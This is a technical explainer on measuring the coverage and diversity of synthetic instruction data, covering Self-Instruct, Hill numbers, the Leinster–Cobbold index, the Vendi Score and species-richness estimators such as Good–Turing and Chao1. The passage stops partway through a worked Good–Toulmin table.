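# Measuring the Coverage of Synthetic Instruction and Preference Data

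## What does it mean for synthetic instruction data to cover a space?

Synthetic instruction data is training text written by a language model instead of a person. It consists of requests like those users make, usually with answers. Developers use it to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that responds to what people ask. They often describe these datasets as diverse or comprehensive. Both words imply that there is a space of possible requests and that the dataset at least partly covers it, but a dataset's size doesn't show what that space is or how much of it the data covers.

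Instruction tuning uses this data to train a model to produce a good response when it receives an instruction. Each example pairs an instruction with a good response, such as a request to summarise an email with a summary. Training on preference pairs usually comes afterwards. A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, one marked as better, and training on many such pairs shifts the model towards the better kind of response. Many diversity scores are based on distances between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, so the distance between two lists roughly indicates how different the texts are.

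### The Self-Instruct loop

Much later work builds on the procedure in Wang, Kordi and colleagues' *Self-Instruct* (2022). They ran it on a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that had no instruction tuning, and then trained the same model on the output.

1. People write 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked instance. These make up the initial task pool.
2. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two model-written, and places them in a prompt as examples. The model continues with new instructions.
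3. The model decides whether each new instruction describes a classification task. If so, it writes the possible labels first and then an input for each label. Otherwise it writes the input first and the output second. The split exists because GPT-3 tended to favour one label: for a grammar-checking task it usually wrote grammatical sentences.
4. A filter compares the new instruction with every instruction in the pool and rejects it if any ROUGE-L similarity reaches 0.7. ROUGE-L scores word overlap by the longest run of words, gaps allowed, that two texts share in the same order. Further rules remove tasks about images, for instance, and outputs that merely repeat the input.
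5. Accepted tasks join the pool, where they can serve as examples in later prompts, and the loop starts again.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. Accepted items return to the pool, so the model's early outputs influence its later ones, although six of the eight examples in every prompt come from the human seeds.

The overlap filter takes little compute, and *SeRL* (2025), a method for training models on limited data, still applies it with the same threshold. But the filter compares only wording. A request for a poem about autumn and a request for verses on the fall season can share no words, so both would pass. "Translate this sentence into French" and "Translate this sentence into Swahili" share four words out of five, which gives a similarity of 0.8. The filter would reject whichever came second, although the two require quite different knowledge. It also compares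 only items that already exist, so it cannot detect when the model never writes a certain kind of task.

To support their description of the data as diverse, Wang and colleagues looked for a main verb and its object in each instruction. About half the instructions had that structure, and those using the 20 most common verbs with their four most common objects made up 14% of the whole set. Most new instructions also had little overlap with the seeds. These results are reasonable evidence that the loop did more than copy its examples, but they don't show whether any tasks were missing, because nobody had listed the tasks the data should include.

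Pipelines from 2025 and 2026 keep the same basic outline but change most of the components. Many start from material outside the generator (the model that writes the data, together with its prompts and filters). *FineInstructions* (2026) turns pre-training documents into instructions with answers and keeps those that a judge model rates at least four out of five. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports 2.1 million examples in the instruction data for Olmo 3, an open model, with about 302,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. Other pipelines plan the space first. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026), Davidson, Seguin and colleagues have a model write a taxonomy of the domain and then generate data from its branches. For preference data, the pipeline in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) samples two candidate replies to the same conversation,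 and a second model picks the better one. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more self-contained method, in which one model writes the prompts and responses and also does the judging.

Newer filters select for more than novelty, which also affects coverage. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) use an agent that writes questions about computer science papers and accepts a question only if a strong model answers it well and a weak model does not. An accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average. From more than 10,000 papers, the agent produced 2,800 accepted questions, and a final quality check left 1,300. Those questions are harder, and models trained on them did better, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be spread over computer science the way the original papers were.

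### Four ideas behind one word

*Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) defines diversity as the "self-similarity" and "coverage" of data. This pairing is common, but it conflates two properties that can change in opposite directions.

Diversity, in the narrow sense, is how many kinds of item a dataset contains, how evenly they occur and how much they differ. Redundancy is the part of the dataset that repeats kinds or content already present. The target space is the set of requests or situations that the dataset is supposed to represent, and target coverage is the share of that space with at least one adequate example in the data.

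Sample coverage is the probability that the generator's next output falls in a category already seen. Its name makes it easy to mistake for target coverage, but a high value means only that the generator is unlikely to produce a new category, and users may still make many kinds of request that the sample lacks. The idea comes from ecology, and *Distance-decay reveals contrasting effects of land-use types on arthropod community homogenisation* traces it back to Alan Turing's work on codes. *On species richness and rarefaction* gives the simplest estimate, known as Good–Turing, which is 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once and n is the number of items. If a large part of the sample consists of such categories, the next item may well fall in a new one. *Status of the Archaeal and Bacterial Census* notes that, in biology, sample coverage mainly reflects how well a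 sample has caught the most abundant organisms.

Suppose a bank wants training data for an assistant, and its staff have listed 20 types of request that customers make. Three imaginary datasets, all with good answers, would score like this:

| Dataset | Categories present | Items repeating a category | Estimated sample coverage | Target coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1,000 requests, 200 on each of five listed types | 5 | 99.5% | 100% | 25% |
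| B: 20 requests, one on each listed type | 20 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| C: 40 requests on 40 subjects, none about banking | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Dataset C has the most categories but is useless to the bank. Dataset A has perfect estimated sample coverage because its generator produces only five subjects. B's estimated coverage of zero is somewhat suspect, since the estimate treats items as random draws. If somebody wrote B by working down the list, the estimate is meaningless.

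Average embedding distance and taxonomy coverage can also give different results when real data is compared with synthetic data, so one can't substitute for the other. Davidson and colleagues compared benchmark datasets with their own synthetic ones. By average distance between embeddings, the real data was sometimes more diverse and sometimes less, but it almost always covered less of the taxonomy. Part of the synthetic data's advantage in coverage is probably built in, because their system generates data from taxonomies.

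The word "adequate" in the definition of target coverage also matters, because a category whose only example teaches a wrong answer is not adequately covered. When an expert reviewed 200 of the Self-Instruct instances, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable, and 54% of the instances were valid in every field. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) argues formally that covering the inputs is not enough, because two examples with similar inputs can push a model in different directions if their responses differ.

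### Variety, balance and disparity

The usual account of diversity in the narrow sense comes from the science policy researcher Andy Stirling. His paper *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (2007) compared uses of the concept in fields from ecology to energy policy and found combinations of the same three properties. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Other things being equal, more of any one means more diversity, but none is sufficient alone.

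His examples show how variety or disparity can mislead when considered alone. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a somewhat smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. The equivalent in instruction data might be 20 ways of asking for a short poem. An energy supply that gets 90% of its output from one of three very different sources may reasonably count as less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar ones, despite its greater disparity.

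The properties also depend on each other. To count categories, someone must first judge which differences are large enough to separate them. Requests for a haiku, a limerick and a sonnet are three categories or one, depending on that judgement. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* points out that the count can never exceed the number of types in the classification. Stirling doubts that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely robust way, because their relative weights are a choice.

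### How the field uses the word

Researchers in language processing rarely make these choices explicit. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) collected 308 papers from January 2019 to July 2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title, of which 269 were relevant. Only 188 of those quantified diversity. In 82 papers, "diverse" had its everyday sense of things being different from one another. The 188 papers used about 80 measures under more than 100 names, and some names referred to more than one measure.

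Counting categories was the most common approach (78 papers), followed by averaging the distances between pairs (52). Three papers used pure measures of balance. That gap seems important for synthetic data, because a dataset with 90% of its items on one task can still score well on a count of categories. The survey selected papers by title and ends in mid-2024, so it may miss better practice in other papers or later work. Estève and colleagues liken the situation to ecology around 1971, when one critic called species diversity a "nonconcept". Ecologists have since moved towards a common family of indices, the Hill numbers, which express diversity as an effective number of equally common categories.

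Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that dataset diversity is a construct, like intelligence in psychology, that nobody can observe directly. Measuring it therefore requires the curator to first define what diversity means for the dataset, then choose observable indicators, and then check the result for reliability (whether repeating the measurement gives the same answer) and validity (whether the indicators capture what the definition describes). *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) gives the example of a dialect diversity measure that lacks validity because it includes only a few of the major dialects.

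Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets presented as more diverse, and found that 52.9% of the creators explicitly justified the need for diverse data. Four datasets that advertised diverse weather used between three and nine weather categories. Some curators assumed that a bigger dataset would be more diverse. In 48.5% of cases, the evaluation relied on how well a model performed after training, which can improve for other reasons, such as shortcuts in the data. If performance is the developer's whole purpose, the claim should be about performance. The review stops at September 2022, before Self-Instruct appeared, so its percentages describe an older generation of datasets. The measurement practices it proposes are easy to apply to synthetic data, and reliability is easier to check than for most kinds of data because a developer can run the generator again and see whether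 the scores stay similar.

### What a testable coverage claim names

A definition of coverage has to specify the target space, what counts as one category, how much weight common and rare categories get, and the reference for comparison.

Coverage is defined only relative to a target space. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for judging synthetic tests of tool-using agents, notes that without knowledge of the domain it is unclear whether a dataset covers the space, so it offers diversity scores that need no outside data. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) instead uses "coverage" for the logarithm of the number of occupied cells in a two-dimensional semantic map. This measure may well be useful, since models trained on subsets of equal size did better as it rose. But no outside list determines which cells should be full, so it is closer to a measure of variety than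 of target coverage.

Measured coverage can depend on the choice of unit. The bank's list might have one entry for card problems or separate entries for lost, stolen and blocked cards, and the same dataset will usually look less complete against the finer list. With very fine units, the space may appear endless, as it did in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), where nearly every item became its own category.

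Coverage depends just as much on how the request types are weighted. If the five types in dataset A account for 90% of what customers ask, then A covers 25% of the types and 90% of the traffic. The 90% figure suits an assistant that handles routine questions, but the 25% figure is safer if the rare types include reports of fraud. The unweighted figure is probably needed for generated data more often than developers report it, because models are weakest on rare requests. Wang and colleagues expected the gains from their Self-Instruct method to be larger on tasks that are common in pre-training text.

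A coverage score has to be interpreted against a reference. A coverage of 60% is impressive if a human-written dataset of equal size reaches 40%, but poor if that dataset reaches 80%. Havrilla and colleagues treat a uniform spread over the whole sample space as the ideal, though they allow that a more sensible prior may suit language better. A log of real requests would set a very different standard. Estève and colleagues found more than 20 uses of measures that compare a dataset with a reference set. In some, the data should resemble the reference, and in others it should differ.

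*Qwen-Scope* (2026) comes close to a full statement of coverage. Its target is a list of safety-related features inside a language model, and an example covers a feature by activating it. Its reference is the coverage that two other methods reach on the same budget, one sampling from an existing safety corpus and the other generating safety-related text at random. Generating text aimed at the listed features covered 99.74% of them, well ahead of both. An outsider can check that number, and can also dispute the claim by asking whether the list includes the safety situations that matter, which the number doesn't measure.

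## What do ecological diversity indices measure?

A developer who has no list to check a dataset against can still sort the items into topics and measure how varied they are. Ecologists have the same problem with species, and many of the indices that people now apply to generated text come from ecology. The classical indices use only pᵢ, the fraction of items in category i, and these fractions add up to one.

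### Hill numbers

The simplest index is the number of categories, which ecologists call richness. Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures the uncertainty about which category a randomly drawn item belongs to. Simpson's index, Σ pᵢ², is the chance that two items drawn at random belong to the same category. Many authors report one minus this value, called the Gini–Simpson index. Richness is a count, Shannon entropy is an amount of information and Simpson's index is a probability, so their values are not directly comparable.

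Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), converts them to a common unit by asking how many equally common categories would give the same value. Suppose there are D such categories. Each has a share of 1/D, so the sum of the shares raised to a power q is D × (1/D)^q, which equals D^(1−q). Setting this equal to the sum for the real dataset and solving for D gives

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

This is the Hill number of order q, named after the ecologist Mark Hill, who proposed it in 1973. It is an effective number of categories. For example, a dataset with D₂ = 7 has the same Simpson's index as one with seven equally common categories. At q = 0, each category present adds 1 to the sum, so D₀ is the number of categories present. At q = 2, the formula becomes 1/Σ pᵢ², the reciprocal of Simpson's index.

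At q = 1 the exponent would be 1/0, but the formula has a limit there. The logarithm of D_q is ln(Σ pᵢ^q)/(1−q), and the numerator and denominator both go to zero as q approaches 1. Differentiating each (L'Hôpital's rule) and setting q = 1 gives Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ divided by −1, which is the Shannon entropy. D₁ is therefore e raised to the power of the Shannon entropy.

Orders below 1 give rare categories more weight than their share, and orders above 1 give them less. *Defining, measuring, and partitioning species diversity* (Tuomisto, 2017) gives perhaps the most intuitive explanation. A Hill number is one divided by the average share, where each share is weighted by itself and the order q sets the type of average. The average is harmonic at q = 0, geometric at q = 1 and arithmetic at q = 2, and it approaches the largest share as q goes to infinity.

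Suppose a generator writes 1,000 instructions in ten topics, with 910 in one topic and 10 in each of the others. The big topic has a share of 0.91 and each small topic has a share of 0.01. The entropy is 0.50, with 0.086 from the big topic and 0.414 from the nine small ones combined. Simpson's index is 0.8281 + 0.0009 = 0.829.

| Order q | Familiar index | Its value here | Conversion | Effective number of topics |
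|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Category count | 10 | none | 10 |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | 0.50 | e^x | 1.65 |
| 2 | Gini–Simpson index | 0.171 | 1/(1−x) | 1.21 |
| ∞ | Largest share | 0.91 | 1/x | 1.10 |

A data engineer measuring coverage would use D₀, which is 10 here. If the target space lists 20 topics, including these ten, target coverage is at most 50%. It could be lower, because ten instructions may be too few to teach a model anything about a topic, and D₀ would still be 10 if a topic had only one.

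D₁ (1.65) and D₂ (1.21) mostly reflect redundancy. A D₂ of 1.21 means that two randomly drawn instructions share a topic 83% of the time. D₁ gives every instruction equal weight, whichever topic it belongs to, and is still far below 10 because most of the instructions are in one topic. If the engineer deletes 900 of the 910 instructions in that topic, the Hill number becomes 10 at every order, although the data has gained no topics. Deleting one of the small topics entirely only lowers D₀ from 10 to 9, D₁ from 1.65 to 1.57, and D₂ from 1.21 to 1.18. If that small topic held the only reports of fraud, someone tracking D₂ would probably not notice the loss.

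Hill numbers are calculated without reference to the target space. In the bank example, dataset C would score 40 at every order and dataset A only 5, even though C contains nothing about banking.

### Why an effective number is easier to read

Jost compares treating entropy as diversity to using a sphere's radius in place of its volume. The radius is a good index of volume, but an engineer who put it into an equation that needs the volume would get dangerous answers. On almost any view, a community of 16 equally common species is twice as diverse as a community of eight, but its entropy is only a third higher, at 4 bits compared with 3.

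Hill numbers behave as intuition suggests because they satisfy the replication principle. Pooling several datasets of equal size that have the same shares but no categories in common multiplies the Hill number by the number of datasets. Adding a second set of 1,000 instructions to the example, with the same lopsided shares but ten new topics, doubles the Hill numbers to 20, 3.30 and 2.41. The entropy more than doubles, from 0.50 to 1.19, as does the Gini–Simpson index, from 0.17 to 0.59, whereas in Jost's example the entropy rose by only a third.

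The difference matters most when the data is already varied. In Jost's example, a treatment lowers a community's entropy from 4.5 to 4.1, which cuts the effective number of species from 90 to 60, though most researchers would describe the change in entropy as small. A quality filter that did the same to a synthetic dataset would reduce its effective number of topics by a third.

Raw indices can also mislead someone who wants to know whether a second generator adds anything new. In another of Jost's examples, Costa Rica and Indonesia each have 50 equally common bird species and none in common. A popular similarity measure divides the average index of the two places by the index for both combined. This ratio is 0.85 with Shannon entropy and 0.99 with the Gini–Simpson index, as if the two places had nearly the same birds. With Hill numbers, it is 0.5, which is correct because each place has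 half of the total species. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) relies on the same property when it applies D₁ to the claims that language models make about a topic, so a model with twice the score is effectively twice as diverse.

### Hurlbert's "nonconcept"

The complaint that Estève and colleagues see repeated in language processing comes from Hurlbert's *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971). Some ecologists then used "diversity" to mean the number of species (richness), while others used it to mean a mixture of richness and evenness. Hurlbert thought the term had come to convey only "something to do with community structure". Two indices could rank the same pair of communities in opposite orders, and he saw no objective way to decide how to weigh richness against evenness. No one had explained what a value in "bits per individual" meant for the organisms either.

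He called diversity a nonconcept and recommended abandoning the word and reporting quantities with a direct biological meaning. Two examples were the probability that two individuals who meet belong to different species and the expected number of species in a random sample of fixed size. He also showed how to convert the probability into a number of equally common species, 1/Σ pᵢ². This is the Hill number of order 2, and he published it two years before Hill's own paper.

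Hill's formula answered a good part of the complaint by giving the rival indices one unit and making them points on a single curve. According to Tuomisto, though, ecologists generally went on treating Hill numbers as just another index until Jost revived the idea. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book by the mathematician Tom Leinster, proves that when categories have nothing in common, Hill numbers are the only measures that satisfy a short list of reasonable axioms. It also extends the theory to categories that overlap.

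Rankings can still conflict under this formula. The lopsided set of ten topics scores 10 at q = 0 and 1.65 at q = 1, while a set split evenly between two topics scores 2 at every order. Ecologists call a plot of D_q against q a diversity profile, and the profiles of these two sets cross at about q = 0.8. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity* (2012), argue that Hurlbert's conflicting rankings are profiles that cross. In the data they report on seabed animals at 16 Norwegian sites, the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. The crossing point can be informative. On a Caribbean reef, the 2005 survey found three fewer coral species than the 1996 survey, but diversity was higher at almost every order above about 0.3 because the remaining species were more evenly spread.

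Hurlbert's point about weights still seems to hold. The data can't determine the right q, and an author who chooses one order after seeing the results can often choose the winner of the comparison. Reporting orders 0, 1 and 2 together makes that harder and takes almost no extra work.

### When categories resemble each other

Everything so far treats any two categories as wholly different. In Stirling's terms, Hill numbers combine variety and balance but leave out disparity.

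Leinster and Cobbold's index adds a matrix Z, in which Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between categories i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) sets out the step from the Hill number neatly. The term pᵢ^q in the sum is pᵢ × pᵢ^(q−1). If different categories have zero similarity, the second pᵢ is also the average similarity between category i and a randomly drawn item. The new index replaces it with the actual average, (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ:

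D_q^Z = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

Leinster and Cobbold call (Zp)ᵢ the "ordinariness" of category i. It is high if the category is common or resembles common ones, and the index falls as average ordinariness rises. At q = 1, the index is again defined as a limit, which equals one divided by the share-weighted geometric mean of ordinariness. The index is still an effective number and obeys the replication principle.

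This makes it much less sensitive to how someone divides the categories. Leinster and Cobbold imagine three species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the last of which taxonomists then split into two of 0.3 each. The Hill number of infinite order doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. If the two new species have a similarity of 0.9, the similarity-sensitive version rises only to 1.75. A developer who can't decide whether haiku and limericks are one topic or two could use the same approach.

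At order 2, the index is one divided by the average similarity of a random pair. If distance is one minus similarity, then average pairwise distance, a common score in language processing, is almost the same measure before conversion to an effective number of items. Like the Gini–Simpson index, it can make large differences in diversity look small. An average distance of 0.95 corresponds to 20 effective items, and 0.99 corresponds to 100.

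A drawback is that someone has to supply the similarities. Leinster and Cobbold compared butterflies in the canopy of an Ecuadorian rainforest with those in the understorey. When they treated all species as wholly different, the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey at every order. When they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the understorey was more diverse for orders above about 1. They admit that the 0.5 was arbitrary, but argue that a similarity of zero is also a choice, and one that ignores what taxonomists know.

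### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, do without categories altogether. Their measure starts from n items and any function that scores the similarity of two items, with a score of 1 for an item and itself. The similarities of all pairs form an n × n matrix K. After dividing K by n, one computes its eigenvalues λᵢ, which give the sizes of the independent patterns that make up the matrix. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

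VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The eigenvalues add up to one because each of the n diagonal entries is 1/n. If the similarity function is also positive semidefinite, no eigenvalue can be negative, so the eigenvalues behave like category shares.

Take four instructions: two copies of a request to summarise a contract and two copies of a request to translate a recipe. The copies have a similarity of 1, and the two requests have a similarity of 0. Divided by four, the matrix is

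| | Contract | Contract | Recipe | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Contract | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each two-by-two block has eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0, so the four eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their entropy is ln 2, so the Vendi Score is 2. The Leinster–Cobbold index is also 2, because every item has an ordinariness of (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

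Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, prove that if items come in groups of identical copies, with nothing in common between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the groups' shares, so the agreement holds for all data of this kind. If the similarity function gave exactly 1 within a topic and 0 between topics, the lopsided set of 1,000 instructions would score 1.65 again, without anybody labelling the topics. Real similarity functions don't do that, so a Vendi Score of 1.65 on actual text wouldn't mean 1.65 topics.

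The score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. Merging identical items and adding their weights doesn't change the score. If a dataset splits into parts with nothing in common, the parts' scores and relative sizes determine the score of the whole. For example, combining two such parts of equal size and equal score gives a dataset with twice the score of either part. The score needs no reference dataset, which Friedman and Dieng present as an advantage. This is a limitation for claims about target coverage, because the calculation doesn't involve anything missing from the dataset.

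*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that the general calculation takes time proportional to n³, which is impractical for a large dataset. When each embedding has d numbers and similarity is the inner product of two embeddings, Friedman and Dieng get the same nonzero eigenvalues from a d × d matrix in time proportional to d²n. There are at most d of these eigenvalues, so embeddings of 384 numbers can't produce a score above 384, even for a million unrelated instructions. The score also depends on the size of the sample, and experiments are needed to show whether it tracks real changes in the diversity of text. The similarity function doesn't have to use embeddings; one variant compares the gradients that examples produce in a model.

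Friedman and Dieng objected that the Leinster–Cobbold index ignores correlations between features. Suppose we replace the duplicates in the four instructions, so that the set asks for a summary of a contract, a summary of a recipe, a translation of a contract and a translation of a recipe. Suppose also that two requests have a similarity of 0.5 if they share either the task or the document. Every item's ordinariness is still (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.5, so the Leinster–Cobbold index stays at 2. But the eigenvalues become 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and the Vendi Score rises to 2.83.

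This looks like an advantage for instruction data, since four distinct requests are surely worth more than two requests repeated. But the result depends on assigning a similarity of 0.5 to requests that share one feature. If that similarity were 0.25, the Leinster–Cobbold index would rise to 2.67.

### Vendi Scores of other orders

The original Vendi Score corresponds to q = 1. Pasarkar and Dieng extend it to other orders by putting the eigenvalues into the Hill formula, (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)). They were concerned about rare groups. One of their toy collections of coloured shapes has four classes, two of them very rare, and its order-1 score is only about 3. At order 1, each eigenvalue counts roughly according to its size, so two tiny ones together add about as much as one moderately small one would. Orders below 1 give the tiny eigenvalues more weight and bring the score closer to 4. Pasarkar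 and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity in the output of generative models, and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

Low orders can give too much weight to small differences. At q = 0, the score is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, so a trivial difference in wording can count as much as a new topic. Pasarkar and Dieng met a version of this problem when they removed one shape that made up about 1% of 20,000 simulated configurations of a small molecule. The scores of order 0.5 and 1 changed significantly, but those at very low and very high orders hardly changed. Pasarkar and Dieng suggest that low orders detect rare classes only when the members of each class are very similar. Instructions on a single topic usually vary a lot, so text is probably more like the molecule data than the coloured shapes, and an order of 0.1 may be a poor default for it.

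The evidence for using infinite order to find duplicates is harder to interpret. The score at that order is one divided by the largest eigenvalue, so a large block of duplicates should lower it. But across 40 image generators, Pasarkar and Dieng found higher scores for models whose output was closer to their training images. They took this as a sign of duplication, which seems inconsistent with the formula.

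### Which similarity-sensitive measure to use

*Which Similarity-Sensitive Entropy (Sentropy)?* (Nguyen, Couch and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches most directly, computing both on 22 image datasets and 31 tables of numbers. It also proves that, for items of equal weight and the same similarity matrix, the Vendi Score is never below the Leinster–Cobbold index at any order from zero upwards. The gap can be large, as on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, where the Leinster–Cobbold index was 12.5 and the Vendi Score was 95.9. For comparison, there are ten digits, and a clustering program found six groups.

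Nguyen and colleagues explain that the 12.5 means the images are as diverse as 12 or 13 completely dissimilar ones. The 95.9 is the effective number of independent base images that one would have to mix, in varying proportions, to produce the collection. Some of these base images look like digits, and others like several digits superimposed.

How the user scales similarity may matter as much as the choice of measure. Nguyen and colleagues computed similarity as e^(−k × distance), where the user sets k. If k is very small, all items count as alike and both measures approach 1. If k is very large, all items count as completely different and both measures approach the number of items, n. The measures give distinct information only between these extremes, and the researchers found no rule for choosing the best k. They advise checking whether the result is near 1 or n and, if it is, trying other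 values of k and choosing one roughly in the middle of the useful range on a logarithmic scale. Readers need to know the scaling to interpret a reported effective number.

They recommend the Leinster–Cobbold index as the default. Computing it takes time proportional to n², compared with n³ for the Vendi Score. It also works with similarity matrices that are not positive semidefinite, and splits easily into diversity within and between classes. They prefer the Vendi Score only for systems with a quantum-mechanical character, or when it is useful to think of the items as mixtures of more basic elements. They don't object to reporting both. Several of them wrote a package for the Leinster–Cobbold measures, *sentropy* on PyPI, which also has a section on the Vendi Score.

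The case for the default is reasonable, but none of the 53 datasets was text, and the images were reduced to two dimensions before the main comparison. The exception for mixtures may also apply more often to instructions than to the data they tested. A request to summarise a contract in French combines a task, a document type and a language, and a developer may well want to know how many such independent elements the data contains. The Leinster–Cobbold index is easier to interpret as an estimate of how many different requests there are.

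## What can an accumulation curve say about what is missing?

Diversity indices describe the items a developer already has, while an accumulation curve also gives some information about what the generator hasn't produced yet. The curve plots the number of distinct categories found against the number of items drawn. It rises steeply at first, when almost every item belongs to a new category, and flattens as repeats become more common.

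Suppose a generator writes 1,000 instructions from one fixed prompt, and they fall into 300 categories. Of these categories, 120 are singletons (exactly one item) and 60 are doubletons (exactly two). The counts come from the raw output because removing duplicates first would change them. The team has to decide whether to pay for another 1,000 instructions.

### The expected curve

Let pᵢ be the probability that the generator's next output falls in category i. If the draws are independent, m draws all miss that category with probability (1 − pᵢ)^m, so at least one draw hits it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^m. Adding these probabilities over all categories gives the expected number found:

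S_m = Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^m)

In the earlier mix of ten topics, one topic makes up 91% of the output and each of the others makes up 1%. After 100 draws, the big topic has almost certainly appeared and each small one has a 63% chance of having appeared, so the expected number of topics seen is 6.7. After 500 draws, it is 9.9.

One more draw raises the expected count by Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^m. This is the expected missing mass (one minus the expected sample coverage), the probability that the next item belongs to a category not yet seen. The slope of the curve therefore shows how often the generator still produces a new category. The curve can go flat even when the data doesn't cover the target space, as it does for the bank's dataset A at five of the 20 listed types.

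### Good–Turing: how much probability is missing

Nobody knows the true pᵢ, but the missing mass can be estimated from the singletons alone:

1. Set aside one of the 1,000 instructions and treat it as the next draw after the other 999.
2. Its category is new to the other 999 only if it is a singleton.
3. If the draws are independent, their order carries no information, so any of the 1,000 could equally well have come last. Since 120 of them are singletons, the chance that the last draw was new is 120/1,000, or 0.12.

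The ratio f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once and n is the sample size, is one minus the Good–Turing estimate of sample coverage. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) reports that Turing had a simple demonstration of the idea, but that I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, later forgot the details.

Strictly, the argument gives the missing mass after 999 draws, which is slightly higher than after 1,000. The usual correction lowers 0.12 to 0.1199, a change small enough to ignore and smaller than the sampling error. One of the intervals that Chang and colleagues compare is f₁/n ± 1.96 × √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of doubletons. In the example, it runs from about 0.09 to 0.15. This interval generally performed well in their simulations with 100 to 1,000 equally common categories.

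When the sample is small, a single singleton can change the estimate considerably. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answered one question about oil producers 15 times. The answers formed six groups, three of them singletons, so the estimated missing mass was 0.20. With one singleton fewer, it would have been 0.13. The paper proposes a correction that pulls the estimate towards 0.5, more strongly when singletons are a large part of the evidence. Across 360 experiments, the correction mostly made estimates more stable in small samples with many rare categories. The worked example doesn't need it, because with the paper's settings it would raise the estimate from 0.12 to at most 0.126.

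### Chao1: at least how many categories are missing

A missing mass of 0.12 could consist of a dozen fairly common categories or thousands of rare ones. The Chao1 estimator gives a lower bound on the number of missing categories. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) derives the equivalent bound for repeated surveys, and the same reasoning works for counts of items.

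Set one instruction aside again. Its category appears exactly once among the other 999 if it belongs to a doubleton. The 60 doubletons contain 120 items, so the next draw has a probability of about 0.12 of landing in one of the current singleton categories. There are 120 of those, so their average probability is 0.001. Categories that haven't appeared at all are presumably no more common than this on average. It would take at least 0.12/0.001 = 120 of them to make up the missing mass. In symbols,

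unseen categories ≥ (f₁/n) ÷ (2f₂/(n f₁)) = f₁²/(2f₂)

Adding the 300 observed categories gives a Chao1 estimate of 420. A version that corrects for bias in small samples replaces the fraction with f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which gives 117 unseen categories and a total of about 417. This version also works when there are no doubletons.

The bound is close to the true number if the unseen categories are about as rare as the singletons. The common categories can vary widely in frequency, since they carry almost no information about the unseen ones. There is no particular reason to expect the rare categories in generated text to be equally rare, and some are probably far rarer than others.

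The estimate is also sensitive to a small part of the data. With 30 doubletons instead of 60, the estimated number of unseen categories would double to 240. With the original 60, the confidence interval formula in Chao and Colwell's review gives a range of about 375 to 491 for the total. This range accounts for sampling variation but not for the possibility that the true total is far above the estimated lower bound.

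### Good–Toulmin: how many new categories the next batch will bring

Forecasting the next batch requires the full set of counts. Suppose the other 120 categories have between 3 and 18 items each, as in the table below.

Rarefaction gives the expected number of categories in a random subsample of the data, which is easier to calculate than the number in a larger sample. A category with k items is absent from a random share x of the data with probability of about (1 − x)^k. If f_k is the number of categories seen k times, the expected number in the subsample is 300 − Σ f_k(1 − x)^k. For half of the example data (x = 1/2), this is about 218 categories.

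The forecast that Good and Toulmin published in 1956 is the same formula with x greater than one, as Li and Li (2020), in *Species Abundance Distribution and Species Accumulation Curve*, point out. If the team draws t times as many items again, x is 1 + t and (1 − x) becomes −t. The expected number of new categories is then

t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − t⁴ f₄ + …

| Times seen | Categories | Term for 500 more draws (t = 0.5) | Term for 1,000 more (t = 1) | Term for 2,000 more (t = 2) |
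|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | +60.0 | +120 | +240 |
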